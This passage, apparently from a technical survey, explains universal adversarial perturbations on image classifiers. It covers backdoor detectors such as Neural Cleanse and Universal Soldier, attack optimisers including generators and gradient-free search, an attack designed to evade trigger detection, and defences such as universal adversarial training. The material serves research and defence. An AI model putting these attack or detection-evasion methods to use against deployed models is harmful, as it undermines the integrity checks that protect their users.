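The three-class classifier from the earlier examples has scores A = 0, B = x₁ − 1 and C = x₂ − 3, and it labels the images (0, 0), (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1) as A. Suppose every image also has a third pixel value, x₃, which is 0 in all natural pictures, and an attacker has trained the network so that C = x₂ − 3 + 10x₃. Clean images keep their labels, but setting x₃ to 1, the trigger, raises the score of C by 10 and moves all three images into C. Before the attack, a universal perturbation needed an l2 norm of 3 to do this, whereas now raising x₃ by slightly more than 0.3 is enough.

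The example also shows that the shortest route into the class can be much shorter than the trigger itself. Wang and colleagues write the general argument as two inequalities. Let δ_t be the size of the smallest change that gives every input the label t, and let |T| be the size of the trigger. Then

δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_k for every other class k.

The first inequality holds whenever the trigger works on every input, because the trigger is itself one such change. An attacker can break it by training a trigger that works only on images from certain classes. The second inequality is only expected to hold, because attackers prefer small triggers to avoid notice and a network without a backdoor should need a large change to put everything in one class.

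### Neural Cleanse

The Neural Cleanse detector measures δ for every class and looks for one that is unusually small. For a candidate class t, it searches for a pattern p and a mask m that change each pixel as follows:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The mask has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the picture completely, and where m is 0, the picture stays the same. An optimiser adjusts m and p to minimise

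J(x′, t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

on a set of clean images. The first term is the usual loss for the label t. The second is the l1 norm of the mask, the sum of its absolute values, so a white square of 4 × 4 pixels has a mask of size 16. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images receive the label t.

This gives one rebuilt trigger per class. To decide whether the smallest is suspicious, Neural Cleanse divides each mask size's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. The result is the anomaly index, and a class counts as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose ten classes have mask sizes of 12, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72 and 75. The median is 65 and the median distance from it is 5, so the class with size 12 has an index of 53 / 7.4, or about 7. The class with size 58 has an index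 of about 0.9.

Wang and colleagues tested six infected networks and their clean counterparts. Every infected network had an index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. In two infected networks, the method wrongly flagged some clean classes, including 23 of the 1,283 in a face recognition network. The rebuilt triggers were smaller than the planted ones, which is consistent with the first inequality. For handwritten digits, the rebuilt trigger had a mask size of 12 and the planted one 16. For one network infected by the Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons, the sizes were 311 and 3,481.

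The search has to run once per class. On the face network it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and Wang and colleagues estimate up to 17 days for the largest networks they tested. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early, then finishing the searches only for the most suspicious classes and a random comparison group.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that Neural Cleanse's search can also get stuck in a local minimum, where no small adjustment improves the solution although a better one exists elsewhere. It then misses even the patch triggers it was designed to find.

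### Aiming DeepFool at one class

Universal Soldier begins its search from a universal perturbation. For each candidate class t, it runs the 2017 loop with two changes:

- As in Hirano and Takemoto's version, the loop skips an image only if x + v already has the label t.
- When the loop needs an extra change Δv, DeepFool heads for the boundary with t instead of the nearest boundary.

The loop uses 300 images and stops when the targeted success rate reaches 0.6. A defender who doesn't know which class is infected has to run it for every class.

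Aiming DeepFool at a class takes one small edit. Instead of picking the nearest class, the method always uses t, with the same score gap g and weight difference d as before:

r = (g_t / ‖d_t‖²) · d_t

*Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) gives this formula for deep networks, with gradients in place of weights, and repeats the step until the label is t or 30 rounds have passed. Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023) published another targeted DeepFool in *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*. A targeted round needs the gradients of only two scores, whereas an untargeted round needs a gradient for every class it considers.

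For a linear classifier, one untargeted step, with its small overshoot, always changes the label, but one targeted step may not reach the target class t. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region of a class in a linear classifier as a polyhedron with one face for each neighboring class. An image leaves its current class by crossing any one face, but to enter t it has to be on the right side of every face of t. The targeted formula accounts only for the face between t and the current label.

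In the original three-class classifier, without the backdoor, the image (3, 0) scores 2 for B, 0 for A and −3 for C. If the target is C, the gap between B and C is 5 and the weight difference is (−1, 1), so the first step is (−2.5, 2.5) and the image moves to (0.5, 2.5). B and C now tie at −0.5, but A still has the highest score, 0. A second step, measured from A, adds (0, 0.5) and brings the image to the boundary between A and C. With the overshoot, the label becomes C.

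The second step works only if the method measures the gap from the image's current label. The 2020 formula always measures it from the original label, B, whose score C has already matched. The gap is then zero, and the image stays in A for all 30 rounds. A deep network's scores are not exactly linear, so the method is less likely to stop completely, but its steps could still become very small.

Even the successful route is not the shortest. Its total change, (−2.5, 3), has length 3.9, while (−2, 3), which has length 3.6, reaches the corner where all three classes tie. So targeted DeepFool approximates the smallest change that reaches t less closely than untargeted DeepFool approximates the smallest change that alters the label.

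On the backdoored classifier, the targeted loop finds the backdoor after updating v once. From (0, 0, 0), the gap to C is 3 and the weight difference is (0, 1, 10), so the step is about (0, 0.03, 0.30). With the overshoot, the same v also puts the other two images in C, so the loop stops. Almost all of v lies along x₃, although nothing in the loop's input identifies the pixel the attacker used.

### From perturbation to pattern and mask

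The perturbation from the loop spreads over the whole picture, while most planted triggers cover a small part of it. The second stage therefore turns v into a pattern and a mask of the kind Neural Cleanse uses, and an optimiser refines both. Its loss has three parts:

- **The classification loss for t.** This is low when the altered images receive the label t. Without it, the optimiser could simply shrink the mask to nothing.
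- **The structural similarity between the original and the altered image.** This measure compares two pictures window by window for brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 if they are identical. The optimiser subtracts it from the loss, which favours changes that leave the picture looking much the same.
- **The l1 norm of the mask.** As in Neural Cleanse, this favours a trigger that covers few pixels.

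The second part is the main addition to the Neural Cleanse loss. Two masks with the same l1 norm can differ greatly in how much they disturb the picture. Unlike Neural Cleanse, this optimiser also starts from a perturbation that already makes the model classify most of the sample as t, which should make a poor local minimum less likely.

After the second stage, the detector compares the sizes across classes. For one ResNet-18 with a backdoor on class 0, the l1 norm was 4.49 for class 0 and averaged 53.76 for the other classes, about 12 times as large.

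The detector has to use the perturbation's size because success alone is not evidence of a backdoor. Hirano and Takemoto's results show that networks nobody attacked also have targeted universal perturbations for their classes. *Pick your Poison* gives an example from Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, where the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an actual airplane and succeeded almost every time, although nobody had poisoned that class.

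### Detection results

Xu and colleagues compared Universal Soldier with Neural Cleanse and with TABOR, a later method that adds penalties for scattered and oversized triggers to the Neural Cleanse loss. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet, and included the input-aware backdoor, in which the attacker generates a different trigger for each image. The table shows how many backdoored networks each method found.

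| Backdoored networks | Universal Soldier | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed triggers, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet subset (160) | 156 | 148 | 143 |
| Input-aware backdoor (15) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (175) | 171 | 148 | 143 |

Universal Soldier also flagged none of the 65 clean networks. The paper's conclusion gives a different count, 157 of 160. The total of 160 appears to leave out the input-aware networks, but without them the tables add up to 156, not 157.

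The input-aware backdoor accounts for 15 of the 23 networks in Universal Soldier's lead over Neural Cleanse. Against fixed triggers, Universal Soldier found 97.5% of the backdoors and Neural Cleanse 92.5%, a modest improvement on networks that the older method already handled well.

Neural Cleanse and TABOR unsurprisingly fail when the attacker uses a different trigger for each image, because both look for one fixed trigger. Universal Soldier also produces a single pattern, so its 15 out of 15 result is harder to explain. Perhaps the triggers share something that the network learned to respond to, and a perturbation computed to work on many images captures it.

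For networks with triggers of 20 × 20 pixels, the paper's text reports that Neural Cleanse takes 1,154 seconds per class, but the matching row of its table averages about 1,435. At those speeds, Neural Cleanse needs three to four hours for a network with ten classes and 13 to 17 days for one with 1,000. Based on DeepFool's speeds in 2015, a pass over 300 images in Universal Soldier's first stage would take roughly four minutes per class at most, and less on newer hardware. The second stage would add to that time.

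### Where it fails: traffic signs

The results were worse on GTSRB, a German collection of traffic sign photographs in 43 classes. Universal Soldier missed 3 of 15 backdoored networks in one group and 2 of 15 in another. Universal Soldier and Neural Cleanse each wrongly flagged 3 of 15 clean networks as backdoored.

The number of classes probably explains some of the false alarms. The detector flags a network if any class has an unusually small trigger, and with more classes, one is more likely to be small by chance. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the Neural Cleanse cut-off. About a fifth of clean ten-class networks would then have at least one such class, as would about 63% of clean networks with 43 classes. The detector actually flagged none of the 65 clean ten-class networks and 3 of the 15 with 43 classes. The sizes therefore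 do not follow a normal distribution closely, but the rate rose with the number of classes as expected. Traffic signs also look alike. A speed limit sign for 30 differs from one for 80 by a single digit, so some classes may be easy to reach without a backdoor.

Suppose one downloaded network in a hundred has a backdoor, and the detector finds 83% of backdoors and flags 20% of clean networks, as on GTSRB. Only about 4% of the networks it flags would contain a backdoor. The rates are uncertain because they come from 45 networks, but a flag on such a task needs a second check.

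### What later detectors kept and changed

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) explains both kinds of error. A clean class with strong features of its own can have a very small trigger, which causes a false alarm or hides the infected class among others with small triggers. A weak backdoor, such as one planted with few poisoned images, may not shrink the infected class's trigger enough for it to stand out.

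Their remedy uses the fact that natural features and the planted trigger both make the infected class easy to reach, while a clean class has only natural features. They prove the idea for a linear classifier in which the weights of each class are a combination of its training images. If the search considers only inputs at right angles to all the training images of a class, a clean class can't score above zero. The infected class still can, because part of its weights comes from images with the trigger. For deep networks, they use a few clean images to learn which internal features belong to each class, and penalise candidate triggers that produce those features.

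Yang and colleagues added this penalty to Neural Cleanse and to PT-RED, a detector closely related to Universal Soldier that looks for the smallest additive perturbation from one class to another. They report better detection on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet. They also designed an attack that is harder to detect, in which some training images with the trigger keep their correct labels. The trigger then works only from the classes the attacker selected, so no small perturbation moves images from every class to the target.

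Size is also a weaker signal in newer models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and found triggers with success rates above 99% for both clean and infected classes. It concludes that the method can't tell the two apart. The mask sizes in its table are less discouraging. In the backdoored models, the infected class had a mask of about 600 to 4,900, while the other classes apparently averaged 17,000 to 20,000. But in the clean model, the class used for comparison had a mask of about 9,900, against roughly 17,400 for the rest, so a cut-off would have to separate a planted weakness from a large natural one.

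*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) computes the smallest change per class in the network's internal representation instead of in the picture, and again flags the class with an unusually small one. The cut-off for "unusually small" has to be chosen for each dataset. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the neurons instead of the input, while *Detection of backdoor attacks using targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the input.

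An untargeted perturbation can help find individual images that carry a trigger. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, compute one from 300 clean images and add it to each suspect image. If the label changes, they treat the image as clean; otherwise, they assume that a trigger is keeping the label the same. This method found 99.6% to 99.9% of the images with triggers in three datasets. However, it also flags every clean image whose label the perturbation fails to change. At the fooling rates the 2017 paper reports on ImageNet, that would be 6% to 22% of clean images.

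A backdoor's target class may also show up as a dominant label. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which adversarial changes to clean images made models classify a disproportionate share of them as the backdoor's target class. But a dominant label doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because GoogLeNet and VGG-16 have dominant labels without a backdoor attack.

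The broadest test of these ideas comes from TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence agencies started in 2020. Neural Cleanse and Universal Soldier both use trigger inversion, which Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially for larger models, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Trigger inversion takes more computation than checking the weights for statistical oddities, and a detector built for images often fails on text. They consider the traditional methods infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search.

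The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a network develops by learning shortcuts from its data, such as linking cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted ones. Some of the clean traffic sign networks that Universal Soldier flagged may therefore have had a real weakness, a point Wang and colleagues had already made about the false alarms of Neural Cleanse. The detector measures how small a perturbation can push every input into one class, which doesn't show whether an attacker or the training data created the weakness.

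## Training the perturbation on one shared loss, and training models against it

The 2017 loop and its targeted versions compute a change for one image, add it to v, and move to the next image. Most later methods keep the network's weights fixed and use an optimiser to adjust v to improve one loss averaged over many images, much as ordinary training adjusts the weights. Neural Cleanse rebuilds its triggers in the same way, but trains a pattern and a mask instead of v.

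### One objective for all images

An attacker would ideally raise the fooling rate itself, but an optimiser cannot climb it. The fooling rate counts changed labels, and a tiny change in v usually changes none, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The loss J, which varies smoothly with v, takes its place. With N images in the sample and yᵢ as the label of image xᵢ, the two objectives are:

- **Untargeted:** make (1/N) · Σ J(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) as large as possible, subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.
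- **Targeted:** make (1/N) · Σ J(xᵢ + v, t) as small as possible, subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.

The procedure is short:

1. Set v to zero.
2. Draw a batch of images from X and compute the gradient g of their average loss with respect to v.
3. Replace v with v + ε · sign(g), or with v − ε · sign(g) in the targeted case. Some methods use another gradient rule, such as the Adam optimiser.
4. Project v back to the cap.
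5. Repeat for a fixed number of batches.

In the 2017 loop, each DeepFool step is as long as the current image requires, regardless of how many other images it moves back to their old labels, so the images at the end of a pass have an outsized influence on the final v. With a batch of m images, each image contributes only 1/m of the gradient. Averaging keeps the part of the gradient that all the images share and largely cancels the parts peculiar to single images. If those parts point in unrelated directions, averaging shrinks them by a factor of about √m, or 11 for a batch of 128. The last batch still has some extra influence, but with a step of 1 under an l∞ cap of 10, it can change each pixel value by at most 1.

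The 2017 loop gave different perturbations for the images (0, 1.5) and (−1.2, 2) depending on their order. When both are in a single batch, their order does not matter, and the averaged gradient at v = 0 is about (0.15, 0.19).

The average loss is only a proxy for the fooling rate, so the perturbation that maximizes it can fool fewer images than another of the same size. In the same example, under an l2 cap of 1.52, the v with the highest average loss is about (0.46, 1.45). It moves the second image into class C but leaves the first just short of it, although (0, 1.52) would change both labels.

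### A clipped loss and a faster attack

The mismatch is worse because the loss has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation gives four images losses of 40, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives all four a loss of 3. The first has the higher average loss, 10.1 against 3, but it fools the network on only one image. The second fools it on all four, because a loss of 3 means the network gives the correct label a probability of 5%.

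*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi et al., 2018) therefore clips each image's loss at a value β before averaging. With β = 9, the averages in the example become about 2.3 and 3, so maximising the average selects the perturbation that fools the network on all four images. In the paper's tests on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the attack was stronger with β = 9 than without clipping.

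They compared their method with the 2017 loop on ImageNet, giving both the same 5,000 training images, ten passes and an l∞ cap of 10. They report accuracy on the validation images, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy with the 2017 loop's perturbation | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy with the shared-loss perturbation | 19.8% | 22.5% |
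| Time for the 2017 loop | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time for the shared loss | 482 s | 953 s |

The shared-loss method was about 20 times faster for GoogLeNet and 6 times faster for VGG-16. It is less certain that its perturbations are stronger, because the 2017 algorithm did worse in this comparison than in its own paper. The 2017 algorithm left 40.7% of images correctly labeled, so its fooling rate can hardly have been much above 60%, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 78.9% for GoogLeNet. By the same reasoning, the shared-loss perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on roughly 80% of images at most, about the rate the 2017 paper gives for the slower method.

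The strength of the attack also depends on the gradient rule. With the perturbation capped at 8, plain gradient steps reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% on clean images to 42.6%. Steps that used only the gradient's sign reduced it to 13.8%, Adam to 13.3%, and gradient steps with momentum to 13.1%. Raw gradients are tiny for images that the network classifies with confidence, and the sign rule and Adam both compensate by rescaling the step.

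Çağatan and colleagues found that an image-by-image loop with projected gradient descent barely lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy. The same kind of sign step works well when an optimiser averages it over a batch, so the loop's poor result may come from processing the images one at a time, and probably not from the small gradient steps.

### Targeted perturbations from unrelated photographs

In 2020, Zhang, Benz and colleagues used the shared loss in a targeted attack based on the idea that images act only as noise. Instead of the network's own training images, they used photographs from COCO and Pascal VOC, which show everyday objects, and Places365, which shows scenes.

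Their loss for one image is

max(highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ).

An image's loss falls as the score for t rises relative to the other classes, and stops falling once t leads by κ. The image then adds nothing to the gradient, so the optimiser works on the remaining images. This has a similar effect to the test in the targeted loops that skips images already classified as t, but here the images are averaged into a single loss.

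Zhang and colleagues prefer a variant that only raises the score of t, since lowering the rival's score might bring features of other classes into v. For the target "sea lion", this variant had the highest or tied-for-highest fooling rate on all five networks, but the highest targeted success rate on only two. The simpler loss above had a higher targeted success rate on the other three.

They ran 1,000 steps with batches of 32 images and an l∞ cap of 10. The table gives the targeted success rates on ImageNet, averaged over eight target classes, by the source of the images used to compute v:

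| Network | ImageNet | COCO | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 48.6% | 47.2% | 42.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 59.9% | 59.8% | 60.0% |
| VGG-16 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 73.4% |
| VGG-19 | 71.6% | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 66.3% | 65.7% | 62.5% |

Using substitute photographs reduces the attack's success rate very little. The largest drop is 7 percentage points, for VGG-19 with Places365, where success varied between targets with a standard deviation of 17 points. Places365, which consists of scene photographs, is the harder test because COCO shares many objects with ImageNet.

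An attacker who wants a particular label still needs the network's gradients, because these perturbations rarely produce the target label on another network. The "sea lion" perturbation for VGG-19 made VGG-16 label 44.5% of images "sea lion", and the one for VGG-16 made VGG-19 do so for 13.7%. For every other pair of networks, the rate was below 2%, although the same perturbations changed 35% to 60% of the labels.

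The published algorithm also rescales v instead of clipping it. After every step, it divides v by its norm and multiplies it by the cap, so v always has the largest permitted norm. With an l∞ cap of 10, rescaling turns the perturbation 16, −4, 8, 2 into 10, −2.5, 5, 1.25, whereas clipping gives 10, −4, 8, 2. Rescaling uses less of the permitted change because a single extreme pixel value can shrink the whole pattern.

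With an untargeted version of the loss and ImageNet training images, Zhang and colleagues reached fooling rates of 88.9% on GoogLeNet, 94.3% on VGG-16 and 90.1% on ResNet-152. These rates are 6 to 16 points above the 2017 paper's under the same cap. They are better evidence that a shared loss also finds stronger perturbations than the timed comparison is, because they are compared with the 2017 loop's best published figures.

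### Networks that generate the perturbation

An attacker can also train a second network, called a generator, to output v. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, feed the generator 100 random numbers, scale its output, add the result to a batch of images and pass them to the network under attack. They backpropagate the shared loss, which includes a penalty on the norm of v, through that network and update the generator's weights instead of v. The scale starts at about a tenth of the cap and rises whenever training stalls.

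Hayes and Danezis's results are more mixed than their claim that their generator consistently beats the 2017 loop. They report error rates, the share of perturbed images that the network mislabels. Under the l∞ cap on ImageNet, the generator led by 2.3 points on VGG-19, 0.2 on ResNet-152 and 3.3 on Inception-v3. Under the l2 cap, the 2017 loop was ahead on VGG-19 (88.6% against 86.0%) and slightly ahead on Inception-v3. The generator had its clearest advantage on CIFAR-10 under the l∞ cap, where it led by 7 to 9 points.

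It succeeded on 73.4% of images for ResNet-152, 65.4% for Inception-v3 and 51.4% for VGG-19 when the target was "golf ball" and the l∞ cap was 4% of the image norm. "Stone wall" was the hardest of three targets on all three networks, although it had been the easiest on Hirano and Takemoto's ResNet-50.

A generator's main advantage is that it can produce different perturbations from different random inputs. On CIFAR-10, a generator trained to produce many perturbations had error rates within about one percentage point of those from a generator trained on a single fixed input.

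Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, built a similar generator at the same time. On Inception-v3, with an l∞ cap of 10, its targeted success rate averaged 52.0% over ten random classes. The generator in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) averaged 66.6% over ten classes under the same cap. Poursaeed and colleagues also stress that a trained generator produces a perturbation in milliseconds. This speed helps attacks that need a new perturbation for each image, but it matters less for a universal perturbation, which an attacker computes only once.

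Zhang and colleagues matched the first of these generators without one, reaching 53.4% on Inception-v3 with COCO photographs. Sun and colleagues (2025) supply a wider comparison, because they ran several attacks to test their defence. For each attack, they computed perturbations for eight randomly chosen targets. The table gives the average targeted success rates on three ImageNet networks, not counting images that already belong to the target class:

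| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) | 71.4% | 70.1% | 58.4% |
| Shared loss, aggregating gradients across batches (2023) | 72.2% | 80.6% | 64.0% |
| Shared loss, projected gradient descent (2019) | 59.4% | 48.4% | 28.1% |
| Generator, Poursaeed and colleagues | 51.2% | 39.3% | 46.0% |

The targets may have differed between rows, and no method had its settings tuned for the comparison. Even so, two direct optimisers beat the generator on every network, so using a generator does not seem to make the perturbation stronger. The choice of loss and optimiser matters more. The weakest direct method also updates v with averaged gradients, yet its success rate on GoogLeNet was less than half that of the strongest.

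### Searching without gradients

Shared objectives also work when the attacker cannot compute gradients. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate perturbations. It scores each candidate by the share of a batch that the network mislabels, minus a penalty if the candidate's norm exceeds a bound. Each new candidate takes each pixel value at random from one of two high-scoring parents, and random changes add variety. The bound tightens over the generations, and the algorithm regularly switches to new images so that the population does not adapt to one batch.

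After 64 generations, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.8% to 40.6% for GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% for ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. These are large drops for a search that uses only the models' outputs, but gradient methods reduce accuracy further. The transformer's smaller drop is weak evidence that it is more robust, since the 2017 algorithm cut the accuracy of another transformer of the same size to 2.2% in tests by Çağatan and colleagues. The penalty discourages large perturbations but does not forbid them, so these figures do not correspond exactly to a fixed limit on perturbation size.

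In the run that Wang, Khosravy and colleagues illustrate, the perturbation became much fainter between the first generation and the last, but the misclassification score rose only from 51.6% to 54.7%.

### The same objective outside image classification

The shared loss works with any model whose output depends smoothly on its input. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, applied it to radio communication. A transmitter adds redundant bits to a message, noise distorts the signal, and the receiver's decoder estimates which message was sent. Several recent decoders are neural networks. A universal perturbation here is one fixed vector added to every received signal, which steady interference or a hardware fault might produce.

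Lei and colleagues' first attack makes a small change to the averaged-gradient method above. Decoders contain hard yes-or-no operations that make gradients unreliable, so the attack adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting gradients.

Their other attack has a closed form. Let qᵢ be the gradient of the loss for received signal i. If the loss is smooth, a move of length a along a unit direction u raises it by at least

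a · (u · qᵢ) − (β/2) · a²,

where β now measures how fast the gradient can change. The best a for this signal is (u · qᵢ)/β, which gives a rise of (u · qᵢ)²/(2β). Averaged over all signals, this is largest when u is the top eigenvector of the matrix (1/N) · Σ qᵢqᵢᵀ, the direction along which the gradients have the largest total squared component. The attacker therefore needs only one gradient per signal and one eigenvector computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did something very similar in 2017, when they computed the singular vectors of the shortest label-changing perturbations.

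The derivation allows the value of a to differ between signals, even in sign, but a universal perturbation is the same for all of them. Suppose four signals have gradients (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2). The top eigenvector is (1, 0), but a small step along it raises the loss on one signal and lowers it equally on another. The averaged gradient is (0, 1), and a small step along it raises the loss on two signals and lowers it on none. The closed form works well only if most gradients have components of the same sign along the top eigenvector.

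In the tests, the eigenvector nonetheless did more damage than the gradient method. For a code that sends 24 message bits as 49 symbols, the decoder CrossMPT failed on one message in 1,500 at a medium signal strength. The gradient method raised this to one in 200 and the eigenvector to one in 160. The gradient method had probably not found the best perturbation, since it maximises the average loss directly and the eigenvector is only an approximation.

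At a higher signal strength, the same decoder went from one failure in 50,000 messages to one in 640 under the gradient method's perturbation, and to one in 9,800 under random noise of the same norm. These figures are hard to reconcile with the stated perturbation size, a norm of one thousandth of the received signal's. The channel's own noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5 per symbol at that strength, and a perturbation of the stated size would shift each symbol by only about 0.001. With Gaussian noise, a fixed shift that small could raise an error rate of one in 50,000 by at most about 7%, whatever the decoder. Reaching one in 640 would take a norm of at least 7% of the signal's, so the perturbations were probably larger than stated. The gap between the fixed pattern and random noise is still informative if the two had equal norms.

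### Fine-tuning on a fixed pool of perturbations

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, which introduced the attack, also tested the earliest defence against it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes through its data. Each training image had a 50% chance of having one of the ten, picked at random, added to it. They kept the perturbation's direction fixed but scaled it for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network, because adding it at full size led to more overfitting.

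They ran the 2017 algorithm again on the retrained network, and the fooling rate under the l∞ cap of 10 fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. They then computed ten perturbations for the retrained network and trained it against them for five more passes. The fooling rate after that was 80.0%, and no further round brought it below 76.2%.

The 2017 paper does not explain why repetition failed, but its other results suggest a reason. Reshuffling the sample gives nearly orthogonal perturbations, so ten patterns cover only a small part of what the loop can find. The network learns to disregard those ten, and the next run of the loop finds others. Each round also trains on a new pool without preserving what the network learned from the old one.

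Hayes and Danezis observed the same pattern over 20 rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, they attacked a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, retrained it on the perturbed images, and trained a new generator against the result. After each retraining, the network correctly labelled nearly all images with the latest perturbations, but the next generator succeeded again. Attack success fell by only 25% between the first round and the last, after which neither the attack nor the defence improved. A network can therefore look almost immune when tested on old perturbations. The same objection applies to region adversarial training.

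### Universal adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues update the perturbation throughout training instead of fixing it in advance. They train the weights w against the worst v within the cap:

minimise over w the maximum over ‖v‖ ≤ ξ of (1/N) · Σ J(xᵢ + v, yᵢ).

Solving the inner problem from scratch at every step would be far too slow, so training keeps a single v throughout. For each batch, the optimiser changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, then changes v by one sign step to raise it. The sign step is as large as the cap, and v is clipped after each step, so two steps can turn a pixel change of +8 into −8. The network therefore can't adapt to one pattern, as it could to the patterns in a pool of ten.

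They tested the CIFAR-10 networks by running the shared-loss attack afresh on each finished network, with a cap of 8:

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a new universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| One-step perturbations for each image | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Seven-step perturbations for each image | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal adversarial training | 93.5% | 91.8% |

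Seven-step training defends against a different perturbation for every image, which is harder than defending against one shared perturbation, and it loses more clean accuracy. It also takes about four times as much computation as universal adversarial training, which takes about twice as much as ordinary training. A variant of universal adversarial training computes the gradients for w and v in the same backward pass, so it takes almost no more computation than ordinary training. Its accuracy on perturbed images was 86.1%.

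The defence also works on ImageNet, though it reduces clean accuracy more there. AlexNet's accuracy under a new perturbation with an l∞ cap of 10 rose from 3.9% to 42.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The variant that needs less compute reached only 28.3% and lost slightly more clean accuracy. A ResNet-101 trained by the full method kept 74.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training. The deeper network did much better, which suggests that AlexNet had too little capacity to learn both tasks, although two networks are too few to be sure.

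This training protects mainly against universal perturbations. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked the hardened CIFAR-10 network with a separate perturbation fitted to each image, its accuracy fell to 17.2%. The training objective is untargeted, and they did not test the network against perturbations aimed at a chosen class.

### Democratic Training

Sun and colleagues' Democratic Training defends against targeted universal perturbations by repairing an existing network rather than training a new one. It needs at most 5% of the training images.

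The method imitates the way a universal perturbation concentrates a deep layer's activity. Sun and colleagues measure this concentration by converting the activations of a layer's neurons into shares pₖ that add up to 1 and computing the entropy, H = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ. Entropy is low when a few neurons dominate. With four neurons, equal shares of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. In the last pooling layer of a ResNet-50, the entropy was about 7.1 for clean images and 5.6 for images with a targeted perturbation. The early layers showed almost no difference.

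The repair has two alternating parts. For each batch of clean images, a generator alters the images in several small gradient steps that lower the entropy of a deep layer, keeping the change within a cap. The optimiser then adjusts the weights so that the network labels both the altered and the clean images correctly. Because the alterations do not target a particular class, the amount of computation does not grow with the number of classes. Sun and colleagues report that the repair takes an average of 19 minutes per network.

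Across seven networks and five datasets, the targeted success rate of existing perturbations fell from 79.4% to 2.8% on average, and accuracy on perturbed images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, reached 81.6% accuracy on perturbed images but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

These headline figures come from perturbations computed before the repair. When Sun and colleagues computed new ones on six of the repaired networks, the average targeted success rate was 23.6%, ranging from 5.8% on GoogLeNet to 40.9% on a ShuffleNet trained on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. The average is far below the 81.3% they report for the same attack before the repair, but eight times the headline rate. They describe it as very low, but that description does not fit the ShuffleNet, which puts about two in five images into the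 attacker's class.

They also tried perturbations designed to keep the entropy high, which would hide the signal the defence detects. The repair cut the success rate of these perturbations to below 1%, but the attacker had apparently computed them on the original network, so this test is weaker than the one with new perturbations.

The method is less effective against untargeted perturbations. The average fooling rate fell from 90.7% to 30.0%, but VGG-19's was still 55.9%. On that network, the entropy of images with untargeted perturbations overlapped with that of clean images, so the repair trains against a shift in entropy that these perturbations barely produce. Perturbations also regain some of their effect when they exceed the cap used in the repair. Raising the l∞ cap from 10 to 15 increased targeted success on the repaired ResNet-50 from 0.2% to 11.5%.

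All seven networks are convolutional, and Sun and colleagues leave transformers to future work. This is an important gap because some vision transformers did badly against the 2017 algorithm.

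## How the stopping threshold and the sample size are set

The image-by-image loops test v on the sample X after each pass and stop once its success rate reaches the threshold, 1 − δ. Methods that train v on a shared loss usually run for a fixed number of batches instead.

### What the threshold decides

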